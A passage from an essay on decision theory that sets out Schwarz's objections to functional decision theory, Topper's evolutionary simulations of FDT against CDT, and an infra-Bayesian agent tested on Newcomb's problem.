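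Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems, and evidentialists will say this is the right standard. A causal theorist will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box as well as on what the agent does. On a third reading, FDT wins in many fair problems, but Schwarz thinks only someone who already accepted FDT would choose that reading.

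### Procreation

Schwarz also constructed a case in which FDT seems to leave its followers worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would much rather live miserably than never have existed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 80 and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that he would not exist if FDT's output were to remain childless. An FDT agent doesn't condition on the fact that he exists, so he calculates:

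having children: 80

remaining childless: (1 − q) × 100

He has children if q is above 20%. At q = 50%, he values having them at 80 and remaining childless at 50. A CDT agent with the same father remains childless and gets 100. So does an EDT agent, who already knows that he exists.

One commenter called the case impossible because the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice. FDT would therefore have told the father to remain childless, unless he had the same belief about his own father, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The regress can also stop if one ancestor was wrong about his own father and had children for that reason. All his descendants would then be right about their own fathers.

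Another commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the FDT agent chooses between a miserable life and no life. But this describes the FDT agent's options using FDT's own hypotheticals, when in fact both men are alive and either could remain childless.

A better reason to question the comparison is that the CDT agent does well only because his father followed FDT. If his father had followed CDT too, the father would have remained childless, and the son probably wouldn't exist. As with the distant twin, a single CDT agent benefits because someone else follows FDT. Across everyone who follows each theory, FDT agents do better only if people who never existed count as scoring zero. Among living people, FDT agents average 80 in this problem and CDT agents average 100. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical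 sense in which FDT agents do better here.

Schwarz and a commenter worked out a similar case without the puzzle about existence. On Monday, a woman pays a dog walker $20. She has read about FDT and concluded that it would tell him to give back $9 if she asked on Friday. She pays him $20 because this amuses her, and would otherwise have paid only $10. She doesn't know which theory he follows. On Friday she explains all this and asks for the $9.

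An FDT agent pays, because that output leaves him with $11 and refusing would leave him with $10. A CDT agent keeps the full $20. The commenter considered the problem fair, because the woman treats both men alike. FDT picks the better of its two possible outputs for its followers, but CDT's followers benefit from that output even more. Choosing the best output for a theory's followers therefore doesn't ensure that they do better than everyone else.

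### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Agents play a game many times, and those who win more have more copies in the next generation. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 7 and mutual defection pays each 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate and agents who always defect. The defectors represent CDT. Before each game, every player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time.

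FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates that the opponent also follows FDT, and otherwise defect. In the first generation, they average 6.8 per game, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. FDT then takes over the population. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, FDT agents never cooperate and spread no faster than defectors. They start to win when its accuracy reaches about 65%. They also take over when defectors initially outnumber them by about nine to one, but only because random mutations keep adding FDT agents until there are enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

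This measures what all of a theory's followers win, including what they gain from each other. Topper also assumed that any two FDT agents who receive the same signal will act alike, which makes their choices depend on each other from the start. The signal reveals which theory a player follows, so FDT agents reward others for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call this unfair when a predictor does it. A simple program that cooperated with its own type and defected against everyone else would do as well against the defectors. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, although EDT agents would presumably cooperate with each other here too.

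The second game has a 99% accurate predictor and transparent boxes with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT quickly takes over. These averages count all the situations that an agent's disposition brings about, and they follow from the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which two-boxers never disputed. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT took over in three of six runs.

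In the last game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average guess. One third of the players guess at random, and the rest follow CDT or FDT in equal numbers. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when estimating the average, and acknowledges that this makes their behaviour rather shallow. A CDT agent can predict other CDT agents without thinking that she influences them. With 10,000 players, her own guess hardly moves the average, so if she predicted the others correctly, she would do about as well as an FDT agent.

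More recently, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Such an agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In their version of the problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The agent chooses a probability of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy. Always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

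Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model in which the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent chose the policy with the highest average payoff in that model, and they scored it by the same average, which covers every situation the policy brings about. They didn't simulate CDT in this problem, but they argue that a CDT agent would two-box. They note that an EDT agent would also one-box.

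An agent that had to learn the value of each act from its rewards might choose differently. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents who learn this way can settle only on ratifiable policies when their rewards depend on their policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes.
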